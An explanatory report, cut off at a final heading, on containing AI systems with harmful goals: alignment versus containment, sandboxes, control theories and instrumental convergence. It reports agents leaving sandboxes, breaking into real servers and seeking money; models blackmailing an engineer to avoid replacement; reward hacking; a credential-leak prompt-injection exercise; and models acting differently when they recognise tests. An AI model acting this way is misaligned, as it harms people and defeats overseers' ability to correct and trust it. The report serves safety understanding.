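# Containing AI systems with harmful goals

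## Alignment, containment and the systems they apply to

In AI safety, containment means limiting what an AI system can reach and do, and being able to notice and stop it, so that it cannot cause serious harm whatever its goals are. The other half of the field, alignment, is the work of giving a system the goals its developers and society intend. Containment is for cases where a harmful goal has arisen despite that work, and developers either have not noticed it or have not managed to train it out.

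Alignment and containment both deal with an unusual kind of software, and its unusual features largely explain why anyone would want containment.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Its developers start with a large network of simple connected units, feed it examples, and let a training procedure repeatedly adjust the strength of the connections until the outputs are good. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights. The developers do not write out the rules the model follows, as programmers did for older software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides training into two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. In post-training,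 developers refine its behaviour, often by rewarding the outputs they like and penalising the others.

For practical purposes, a model is its weights, which are stored in files. Anyone with a copy of the files can run the model, and some developers publish theirs for download. A limit that a company sets on its own servers therefore applies only to the copy running there.

The weights are also hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even the people who build models often find it difficult to predict how and why they acquire new abilities, and why they behave as they do. A developer who wants to know what goals training has produced has to infer them largely from the model's behaviour. Training can go wrong when developers reward an imperfect stand-in for the objective they had in mind, which researchers call goal misspecification. It can also go wrong when the system learns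 a goal that fits all its training examples but diverges from the intended goal in a new situation (goal misgeneralisation). Testing may not reveal either fault.

A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. The model receives an instruction and a description of the tools it may use, then writes a request, for instance to open a file or run a command. Ordinary software around the model, which developers call the scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then writes its next request, and a long job can repeat this loop hundreds of times. The model never accesses a server directly. Containment depends on this, because each of the model's actions passes through software that people can inspect and restrict.

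### One coding agent, two questions

Suppose an online shop gives a coding agent access to its servers and asks it to find out why the checkout page is slow. The agent reads the code, runs some tests, rewrites a database query and restarts the service. This useful work requires access to the code, a machine where the code runs, and perhaps a database containing customers' addresses.

Alignment concerns whether this agent's choices are aimed at doing the job honestly. An aligned agent that cannot find the fault reports that it cannot. A misaligned one might switch off the failing test and report success or, much worse, use its access for some purpose that the shop never learns about. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and they add that whose intentions count depends on the context. Several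 parties' intentions could count even in this small case. The shop wants a fast checkout page, the company that trained the model wants it to refuse illegal requests, and the customers want their addresses kept private.

The containment question is what the agent could damage if it did not want to do the job honestly. To answer it, the shop can check which machines the agent can connect to, whether it holds a password that would let it delete the backups as well as the database, whether and how soon anyone would notice if it sent customer records out of the company's network, and who can cut it off and how long that would take. The answers do not depend on the agent's goals. The shop can work out most of them before the agent first runs, but it has no comparable way to list those goals.

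Much of the practical work goes into sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where a program or agent runs with restricted access. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses them in training and testing to limit the code a model can execute and keep its actions from reaching outside systems. For some tasks, the company also turns off internet access.

How tightly to contain an AI system is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes three designs. The Claude chatbot runs code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers that lasts only for the session. The company's coding agent works on the programmer's machine, where a sandbox lets it read files and write inside the project folder but blocks network access by default. A third product, for office workers who cannot be expected to evaluate code, runs commands inside a virtual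 machine, a simulated computer within the real one, which can access little beyond the folder the user has picked.

The chatbot has the least to damage in its environment, but it is also the least useful of the three systems because it cannot reach the user's files. The shop faces the same tradeoff between safety and usefulness. It could confine its agent to an environment with a copy of the code and invented customers, where the agent could not steal real addresses. But if the checkout page is slow only under real traffic, the agent may never find out why.

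An alternative to a boundary is to have a person approve each step. Anthropic tried this first with its coding agent and found that users approved roughly 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Adding a sandbox cut the requests by 84%, because the agent could work inside a fixed boundary without asking.

Anthropic uses "containment" only for the boundaries themselves. "Isolation" is a more exact name for those, and "containment" should also include detection and response, because nobody is warned when an unmonitored boundary fails. "Control", which is common in company documents and in research, is broader still. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including the ability to adjust or halt it.

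### Three sources of harm

The agent could harm the shop's servers in three ways. An employee might misuse it, either maliciously or, probably more often, by telling it to run a destructive command that the employee does not understand. An outside attacker might hijack it through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, so that the agent follows them as if they came from the shop. Or the agent might act on goals of its own.

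The rest of this report covers harm that comes from a system's own aims. Anthropic sorts the risks of its products in much the same way, but its category of "model misbehavior" is broader. It covers any harmful action that no one asked for, including mistakes by an agent that has misread its situation. Between mistakes and harmful aims are cases where a model gets past a restriction because the restriction kept it from finishing its task. Anthropic has seen its own models do this, including leaving a sandbox to finish a job. Finishing a job is not a hostile goal, but the model still disobeyed the restriction. The company also observes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, so improvement does not necessarily reduce the risk.

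Bengio and colleagues divide the risks differently, separating malicious use from malfunctions and putting loss of control under malfunctions. Under that scheme, an agent with harmful goals is a malfunctioning system. This is fair from the developer's point of view, since the system is not working as intended, but the term understates the problem because, unlike most broken machines, an agent with the wrong goal may work very well.

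Distinguishing the sources matters because some remedies for one do nothing for another. The shop can discipline the careless employee and screen incoming files for planted instructions, but neither measure addresses an agent whose own goals are harmful. Such an agent needs no accomplice and has valid credentials from the start. Much of the protection against misuse and hijacking lies in the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests and ignore instructions from strangers. This protection assumes that the model broadly shares the developer's goals. If it doesn't, the shop has to rely on the limits it has set outside the model.

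Limits of that kind work against all three sources. Credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak out of it, and Anthropic notes that this holds whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that has found a "creative" path. In an exercise the company ran in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving the coding agent routine-looking instructions, which included sending the colleague's credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Its training was little help because the request came from the legitimate user and there was nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped the leak.

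The limits that would have stopped the agent in this exercise, which no one suggests had a harmful aim, would also have stopped an agent that wanted the credentials for itself. A company may therefore already have a fair part of the controls it needs to contain an AI system with harmful goals, even if it has no opinion on whether AI systems can have such goals. Its experience with ordinary attackers is also evidence about this harder case, though imperfect, because an agent starts inside the systems that an attacker has to break into and may have read the documentation.

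### Why the question is practical in late 2026

For a long time, most AI models could do little except answer questions. Containing a system that only produces text for a person to read is a different and mostly easier job than containing an agent. Agents can now do more and have more access, and some have used that access in ways earlier models did not.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their ability by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, at which an agent has a given chance of success, commonly 50%. To find it, researchers estimate how long each task in a large set takes an expert, mostly by timing people, and fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs unattended. An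 agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

By the spring of 2026 the best models had become too capable for the test, and METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for METR's new tasks are estimates.

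These are mostly self-contained tasks with a checkable answer, and everyday work is messier. METR also asked models to design evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff found none of them good enough. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Agents are therefore far from fully reliable, but this offers little reassurance about containment, because an agent has the same access during the tasks it fails as during the ones it completes.

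The access is wide. Anthropic wrote in May that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

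In assessing this kind of access, Anthropic separates how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. It says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with every new ability and permission. A falling misbehaviour rate can therefore hide a rising expected loss. If an agent goes wrong a tenth as often as its predecessor but can reach systems worth a hundred times as much, the expected loss is ten times higher.

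This kind of failure has already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These cases do not settle whether any of the agents had a harmful goal, since an agent can exceed its authority without one. But they do show that operators can be wrong about what an agent will do and what it can reach.

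How far can limits on an AI system make up for not knowing its goals, and do those limits still hold once the system is more capable than the people who set them? The answer depends partly on where alignment stops and containment starts, and on what it would mean for a machine to intend harm. It also affects whether alignment or containment should come first, and what engineers, companies and governments would have to do before anyone could rely on the limits.

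## Where alignment ends and containment begins

Many discussions of the line between alignment and containment go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which studies how people might stay safe from machines far more intelligent than they are. Bostrom compares the developer of such a machine to an employer who cannot be sure that a new employee will act in the employer's interest. Good behavior under observation does not remove this doubt, because a sufficiently clever machine could behave well for as long as people were watching. He divides the methods of control into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

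### Bostrom's eight methods

Four of the methods belong to capability control. Boxing puts the system in an environment where it cannot do harm, with as little outside contact as possible, though it needs some to be useful. Incentive methods leave the system free to misbehave but arrange its surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals better, much as fines and reputations do for people. Stunting limits the system's abilities or information. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on the book, mentions the main difficulty with stunting, which is that a strong system may infer a great deal from very little. Tripwires are tests that the system does not know about, and it is shut down if it fails one.

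The other four belong to motivation selection. Direct specification means writing the desired goals or rules into the system, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, gives an example of how this could go wrong, in which a robot that must not let any human come to harm puts everyone into an artificial coma. Domesticity gives the system only modest goals, confined to a small scale and a narrow setting. The standard example is an oracle, a machine whose one goal is to answer questions correctly. Indirect normativity replaces the list of values with a procedure for working them out, for instance by considering what people would want if they had thought about it long and hard. Augmentation starts from a mind whose motives are already acceptable, most obviously a human one, and makes it more intelligent.

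Boxing is still used, as in the sandboxes around today's coding agents, but developers now shape a model's goals mostly by training and hardly ever by writing them out as code. A more basic problem is that two of the methods seem to be in the wrong family. Incentives work through what a system wants and don't restrict it. One version in Bostrom's chapter clearly changes the system's preferences, by making it discount future rewards so steeply that no long-term plot is worth the risk of detection. Domesticity limits what a system does, as a box would, but the limits are part of the system's own goals. As Danaher notes, it works only if the system and its developers agree on what counts as a small and limited action.

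### Motives and options

Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, draws the line slightly differently in *Option control*. He contrasts motivation control, which tries to give an AI's motives certain properties, with option control, which tries to do the same for its options. An option here is what would happen if the AI did a particular thing, so it depends on the AI's surroundings as well as its abilities. Even a mediocre system has some very bad options if it has the password to a bank's payment system, whereas a brilliant one on a disconnected computer has few options. "Option control" is an improvement on Bostrom's "capability control", because an online shop that takes the backup password away from its coding agent makes the agent safer but no less capable.

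Elsewhere, Carlsmith uses "control" to mean influencing which options an AI has, and "alignment" to mean influencing which of those options it is motivated to pursue. This sense of "control" is narrower than the one in most company documents. It is broader than containment because it includes improving an AI's options by rewarding cooperation, as well as limiting them.

At the extremes, option control would keep people safe from a system with the worst possible motives, and motivation control would keep them safe from a system that could do anything. Most trust between people relies on some of both. For example, an employee may be reluctant to steal, but the employer still locks the till. Carlsmith suspects that people are comfortable with one another's motives largely because society restricts what any individual can do, rather than because many people in history have turned down power they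 could have taken.

His account also explains why motives are so hard to check. A developer depends on a system's motives only when the system has a harmful option and the developer is counting on it to refuse. But the developer cannot safely test this by giving the system a real chance to do catastrophic harm. The developer must instead use evidence from situations where misbehaviour would be harmless to judge how the system will behave when it would be harmful, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Removing the harmful option avoids this problem, but also rules out any useful work the option made possible.

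### Aligned but unsafe, safe but unaligned

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AI that works like a human brain, distinguishes between aligned and safe systems. He calls an AI aligned if its motives are the ones its designers intended, and safe if its actions cause nothing its designers would consider a catastrophic accident. Deliberate misuse therefore does not count against safety. Byrnes admits that this sounds odd but compares it to "nuclear weapons safety", which does not cover an authorised launch either.

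An aligned AI can be unsafe. Its designers might ask for plans for a fusion power plant and forget to ask whether the same plans make it easier to build nuclear weapons, an example Byrnes takes from another researcher, John Wentworth. Or a well-meaning AI might try to build a well-meaning successor and get the successor's motives wrong. A sandbox would do little about the power plant, because people would build it. The sandbox could help with the successor if the AI could not launch a new system without someone's approval.

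An unaligned AI can likewise be safe. Byrnes imagines a computer in a sealed box at the bottom of the ocean, which its owners later dredge up, burn unopened and launch into the sun. That system couldn't be dangerous whatever its motives, but nobody would pay for it. Once people read its answers and act on them, the AI can affect the world through them. Byrnes concludes that every route to safety without alignment is either implausible or so restrictive that it amounts to not building the AI. This puts him on one side of a dispute about whether alignment or containment should come first. He still wants better sandboxes, especially for early training, when a system's motives are unsettled.

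One route Byrnes considers is restricting an AI to "low-impact" actions even if nobody can control its motives. He can see this working in a brain-like AI only if the AI wants to keep its impact low, so he treats it as a kind of alignment. He is surely right, and the same reasoning applies to Bostrom's domesticity, because a limit that exists only in a system's motives fails when those motives go wrong.

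### Would it hold if the aims were bad?

This suggests testing any safeguard by asking whether it would still work if the system had a harmful aim. A safeguard that would still work is containment, and one that works only because the system's aims are good is alignment. Danaher describes capability control in nearly the same terms, as limits that make a system harmless "whatever its motivations might be". The idea is also familiar in computer security. SecureWorld's *AI Agents Don't Have to Follow Directions*, an article from June 2026, recommends enforcing rules on each action "regardless of intent", and compares the alternative to handing someone a full ring of keys and expecting them to use only one.

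Training a model to refuse certain requests is alignment, because the model keeps the ability to fulfil them and only its training stops it. A model with a harmful aim might still refuse strangers' requests, so its developers could learn little from those refusals about what it would do for its own purposes. Even in ordinary models, the training is not very robust. Carlsmith points out that developers find it very hard to make good behaviour withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's training, even though the models are capable of behaving well and the developers can tell when they don't. A separate filter that blocks answers to the same requests is containment, although a user might not notice the difference.

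Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is harder to classify as alignment or containment. Like refusal training, it changes the weights. But a model that wants to cause an epidemic and doesn't know how is no more able to do it than a well-meaning model with the same gap, so the safeguard passes the test for containment. Unlike a sandbox, it also remains in place when someone copies the weights, at least until someone trains the knowledge back in. If the training has only taught the model not to show what it knows, however, it amounts to refusal training. Even a real gap may not last, because an agent with internet access can look up what is missing, and a strong enough model may be able to work it out. At best, then, removing knowledge contains a weak model without internet access fairly well, and a strong model with access much less well.

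Rewards for cooperation are also hard to classify with this test. If the reward is part of training, it adjusts the weights, and this is ordinary alignment. But a developer could also offer a finished system a bargain, such as extra computing time in return for honest work. Whether the bargain would hold for a system with bad aims depends on what those aims are. A system that wants a modest amount of something soon might accept. One that wants as much as possible of something its developers would never grant has little reason to accept, and one that could take the reward without cooperating may prefer to do that. The system also has to believe it will receive the computing time, or the offer gives it no reason to cooperate. Such a bargain is not clearly alignment or containment, and it probably needs to be backed by real limits on the system that make the alternatives unattractive.

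An off switch can be a form of alignment or of containment. It is alignment if it depends on the system accepting shutdown. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and developers can try to train this disposition into a model. Carlsmith remarks that the disposition is not a very human one, since people may be reasonably nice but are not especially willing to let others switch them off or modify them. A shutdown would defeat most harmful aims, so a system that had acquired such an aim would have a reason to resist. Its acceptance is therefore most likely to be missing when someone needs it.

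Cutting a system's power does not require its agreement, so it is a form of containment. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to such basic measures and suggested shutting down the power station if necessary. But this stops only the copies that depend on that power supply, and someone has to realise that it is time to do it. A limit that does not depend on the system's goals may still fail because of the system's capabilities, and whether any boundary would hold against a system more capable than its keepers is a separate question.

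Many real safeguards combine containment with reliance on the agent's alignment. Suppose the shop's coding agent cannot change the live website until an employee approves, and the employee decides by reading the agent's own summary of the change. The approval step is containment because the agent cannot get around it. But the employee relies on the agent to summarize the change honestly, which depends on its alignment. If the employee reads the code instead, the safeguard depends less on the agent's aims, though an employee who doesn't understand the code must still trust the agent.

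### The risk as a product

The distinction also gives a simple way to write down the risk from harmful aims:

risk = chance of harmful aims × chance that containment fails, given harmful aims × harm if it fails

In an invented example, a company's agent has a 10% chance of having harmful aims, and containment has a 20% chance of failing if it does. The chance of both is 2%, so if the harm would cost £50 million, the expected loss is £1 million. Alignment reduces the chance of harmful aims, and containment reduces the chance that an agent with such aims causes the harm. Containment can also reduce the £50 million by limiting the blast radius, which is the most damage a failure could do given what the failed component can reach.

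The 20% has to be the failure rate for systems with harmful aims, and a company that counts containment failures across all its systems will get a different number. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in ten such agents has harmful aims. Containment fails for 20% of these and for 0.5% of the agents with acceptable aims, which cross a boundary only by mistake or to finish a job. The overall failure rate is then about 2.5%. Multiplying this by 10% gives a risk of 0.25%, about an eighth of the correct 2%. The two rates differ because a system with a harmful aim may look for weaknesses and wait for a good moment to use them. Carlsmith counts the possibility that an AI may actively work against its developers' safety efforts among the main difficulties in giving AI systems safe motives.

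Conditional probabilities are also useful when people disagree about the premises. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) asks his audience to consider separately whether AI systems might become able to disempower humanity and whether, if they could, they might be motivated to do it. Someone who finds the first claim far-fetched can still think seriously about the second. Similarly, a security engineer who doubts that AI systems will have harmful aims can still estimate how well a sandbox would contain one that did.

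Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent can give a badly wrong estimate of the risk when nobody knows how hard the underlying problem is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI safety is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the chance of harmful aims is 2% and the chance that containment fails against them is 5%. If it is hard, the chances are 18% and 35%. Multiplying the averages, 10% and 20%, gives the same 2% risk as before. But the risk is 0.1% in the easy case and 6.3% in the hard case, which averages 3.2%. Harmful aims turn up mostly in the hard case, where containment is also weaker, so containment fails against them 32% of the time rather than 20%. Carlsmith sets up the overall chance of failure in much this way, by considering each possible version of the problem and how well people would cope with it.

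The two probabilities are likely to rise together, because both depend on how capable the system is. As an AI becomes more capable, more situations give it a dangerous option, unless the limits on it improve at the same pace. Carlsmith observes that this leaves developers with fewer situations in which they can safely test its behaviour. They therefore know less about its aims while the limits on it are under more strain.

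Better containment may also help developers with alignment, because a secure sandbox lets them study an unfinished system and find and correct a harmful aim. But success with alignment can weaken containment, because a company that comes to trust its agents tends to give them more access, as Anthropic has done.

### Containing a system and controlling it

People often use "containment" and "control" as synonyms. For example, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) has a second headline that calls the same difficulty AI's "agent containment problem". According to the article, researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent more incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

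Ritika Verma, a cybersecurity specialist at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, thinks containment and control should be kept distinct. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after agents broke out of tests that summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the agents can do. Operators need to see what agents are doing in order to contain or control them.

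The shop could isolate its agent without controlling it. Even if the shop blocked every connection except the ones to its code and its product database, and the block held perfectly, the agent could use its legitimate access to alter prices without crossing any boundary. The shop could also control an agent that had very wide access, if an attentive employee watched its work and could stop it within seconds.

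Taken literally, Verma's claim is a little too strong, because a computer with no connections confines its software whether or not anyone is watching. But hardly anyone wants to use an agent that way, and her point seems right for an agent with some access to the outside world. An operator who cannot see what the agent is doing doesn't know whether the boundary has held, and cannot respond if it hasn't.

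The Institute for Security and Technology defines loss of control as a model departing from its authorised constraints to the point where a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the undesired outcome. By this definition, an agent that leaves its sandbox has not escaped control if someone notices and stops it in time. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) therefore proposes a scale of warning signs for policymakers to monitor. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. At level 4, incidents are widespread, with evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain.

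The scale is meant to prompt action while containment is still possible. But it relies largely on incidents that people have noticed. An industry poor at detecting misbehaviour would record few incidents and give itself a reassuringly low score, and agents good at concealment would lower the score further.

Detection matters just as much when "containment" refers to what happens after a failure. Gruetzemacher (2026), in a proposal for managing AI emergencies, makes containment part of the response once a system is already operating outside human control. This is closer to how firefighters use the word, and it requires that someone has noticed the failure and reported it.

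In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming them. It restricted the agents' internet access, reconsidered how it designs the tests, and began monitoring the agents in real time. Without real-time monitoring, an agent that misused its remaining access could have continued until someone read the logs.

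## What it means for an AI system to intend harm

Estimating the chance that an agent has a harmful aim requires first deciding what counts as one. People usually judge intention by what they think was going on in someone's mind, and nobody knows whether a language model has a mind in that sense. For containment, a weaker definition of intention is enough, one that doesn't depend on whether the model has a mind.

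### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered such an idea in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physics. The second is to rely on its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The third, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as having beliefs and desires and expect it to act on them. Nobody can predict a chess computer's next move by following its circuits, but anyone who assumes that it wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. In Dennett's view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

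As a working definition, a system has an aim if, when circumstances change, it adjusts its methods to reach the same outcome. For example, it tries another route when someone blocks the first. Systems can have aims to different degrees. A thermostat barely qualifies because it can only switch the heating on and off, whereas a coding agent may have hundreds of ways to make a test pass.

The definition doesn't require the system to be conscious or malicious. A chess computer meets it, and few people think the computer feels anything about losing. An agent could also persistently try to copy customer records to an outside server without bearing the customers any ill will. The blogger dynomight suggests that "wanting" may be the wrong concept for a machine. Even if so, a shop that correctly predicts its agent will keep trying to copy the records knows enough to decide what limits to set.

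An AI system's aims are harder to measure than to define. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a proposal to score a system by how well we can predict its choices if we assume it is pursuing a given goal. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze scores zero for wanting the cheese, and one that always takes the best turn gets the top score. But if the maze has no cheese, we can't tell from the mouse's movements whether it wants any. Similarly, an agent's behavior in a sandbox with nothing worth stealing provides no evidence about whether it would steal.

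They also point out that the same behaviour fits many goals. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. An agent that speeds up a checkout page may be aiming for a fast page or a good result on the speed test, and the two goals produce the same behaviour until they conflict. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This is a good reason to distrust any single number for how harmful an agent's aims are, though it matters less for predicting what the agent will do next.

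### Harm as an end and harm as a means

Suppose the shop's agent leaks customer records. The leak might be the agent's goal. It might be a means to something else, such as getting money for more computing time. Or it might be a side effect, if the agent moved some files somewhere public to free up disk space.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a formal account of intention in AI systems, offers a way to separate these cases. It ties an intended outcome to the agent's reasons for choosing one action over another. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as content with a different action that was guaranteed to bring the outcome about. If the files were going to leak anyway, an agent that wanted the leak would have no need to move them, while an agent that wanted disk space would still do so. To tell whether leaking the records was an end or a means of getting computing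 time, one could give the agent the computing time and see whether it still tried to leak them.

The definition assumes that the system acts on a good causal model of its surroundings, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how far language models do this. The distinction still matters because an agent can cause harm deliberately without valuing it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal could lead a capable system to do harm, and Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as "instrumental convergence".

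The argument is that a system competently pursuing any goal is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more money, computing power and knowledge. A capable enough system would work this out. Systems with very different final goals would therefore tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, and might harm people who stood in the way. In Omohundro's example, a chess-playing robot built without special precautions resists being turned off and tries to copy itself onto other machines, because both serve its goal of playing chess.

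One objection is that this shows only that power would be useful, not that a system will seek it. Gaining power takes time and risks detection, so an agent that has to fix a checkout page by Friday has little reason to try. Developers also don't pick goals at random from everything a mind could want. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argued in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that the case would be weak even if they did. He found that systems with random desires would lean towards preserving those desires and keeping their options open, but found no such bias towards most other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources.

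The objection is strongest for short tasks and modest goals, but developers are giving agents longer tasks. There is already some small-scale evidence that agents seek resources. Anthropic found that one of its models looked for money during a 2026 cybersecurity exercise because its plan seemed to require a payment. The model had no grand ambition, and Anthropic saw no attempt to evade oversight. This supports a modest version of the argument, in which agents adopt whatever subgoals a task seems to need, but it is little evidence of whether they would try to gain power in general.

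### Four explanations for the same deletion

Suppose the shop finds that its agent has deleted the checkout page's error logs. One of at least four possible explanations is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, without doing what the scorer intended.

| Explanation | What happened | What should prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The agent thought the logs were temporary files | Telling it what the files are |
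| Reward hacking | The shop scored the agent on the number of logged errors, and an empty log contains none | Changing the score |
| An attacker's instructions | The agent read a file in which someone had planted an order to delete the logs | Removing the planted text |
| A stable harmful aim | The logs showed the agent copying customer records | None of these, because the agent would look for another way to hide the copying |

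Dynomight divides alignment into making an AI know what people want, making it want the same thing, and making it succeed at what it tries to do. A mistake is a failure of knowledge or success, and a harmful aim is a failure of wanting. Reward hacking is harder to classify, because an agent that reduces a shop's error records instead of its errors may know that this isn't what the shop wants, yet have no interest in harming it.

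The four cases can overlap. A hijacked agent may pursue the attacker's goal as flexibly as if it were its own, so it has a harmful aim in the functional sense for as long as the planted text affects it. Anthropic has also found that a model that learns to reward hack, by exploiting flawed scoring in training, can become seriously misaligned in other ways.

In principle, the shop can tell the cases apart by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes, but it may have only one incident to study and no way to recreate the exact conditions. An agent with a harmful aim would also have a reason to pass the deletion off as a mistake, so its own explanation is least reliable in that case, which is the most important one to identify.

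### An attempt to tell mistake from intent

Anthropic tried to answer this kind of question about Claude models that attacked real systems in 2026, during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. In July, the company said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Its main evidence was that the models regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

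Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. Investigators showed the result of each action the model took during the incident to a separate copy of the model, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when it was not in the middle of a task.

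The investigators then reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. At one point in the incident, the hints raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. If it had attacked simply because it mistook the systems for fake ones, the hints should have made more difference. But when the investigators added one line stating that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, it stopped pursuing the attack by that route in every run, whereas a model determined to do damage would presumably have continued.

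Anthropic attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. The model seems to have tolerated harm in order to finish, which is neither an innocent mistake nor a stable harmful aim. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found much the same when it recreated a separate incident involving the same model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less pronounced results.

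Each of Anthropic's methods has weaknesses. A model may not write down everything that influences it. The answers to follow-up questions depended on the wording, and Mythos 5's answers included an admission of possible harm in 27% of cases when it was told the answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise. In the reruns, the model may just have been continuing what the record showed it had already done. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words sometimes produce false descriptions. Anthropic also had the model's weights and a full record of each incident, which an ordinary customer would not have.

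### The blackmail experiments

A laboratory experiment can vary the circumstances deliberately. Anthropic's June 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In its best-known scenario, a model managing a company's email learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic had already tested its own Claude Opus 4 in a similar set-up. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer".

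In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports more generally that models chose harmful actions under enough pressure, either to achieve their goals or to keep operating, which makes the blackmail a means in both cases.

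The obvious criticism is that the scenario was contrived. The emails presented a threat and compromising information close together, and left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. A system trained on a lot of fiction might well treat this as a plot that calls for blackmail. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said that, at the time, it knew of no such behaviour in real use. More generally, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls.

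The 96% figure shows that the models' training had not ruled out serious harm as a means to an end. It is not an estimate of how often an office agent would blackmail someone. It also doesn't show a stable aim, which would require the model to keep seeking the same outcome in many different situations.

In a further experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This counts against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious fiction, and suggests that a model can look much safer when it recognizes a test.

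### When models recognise tests

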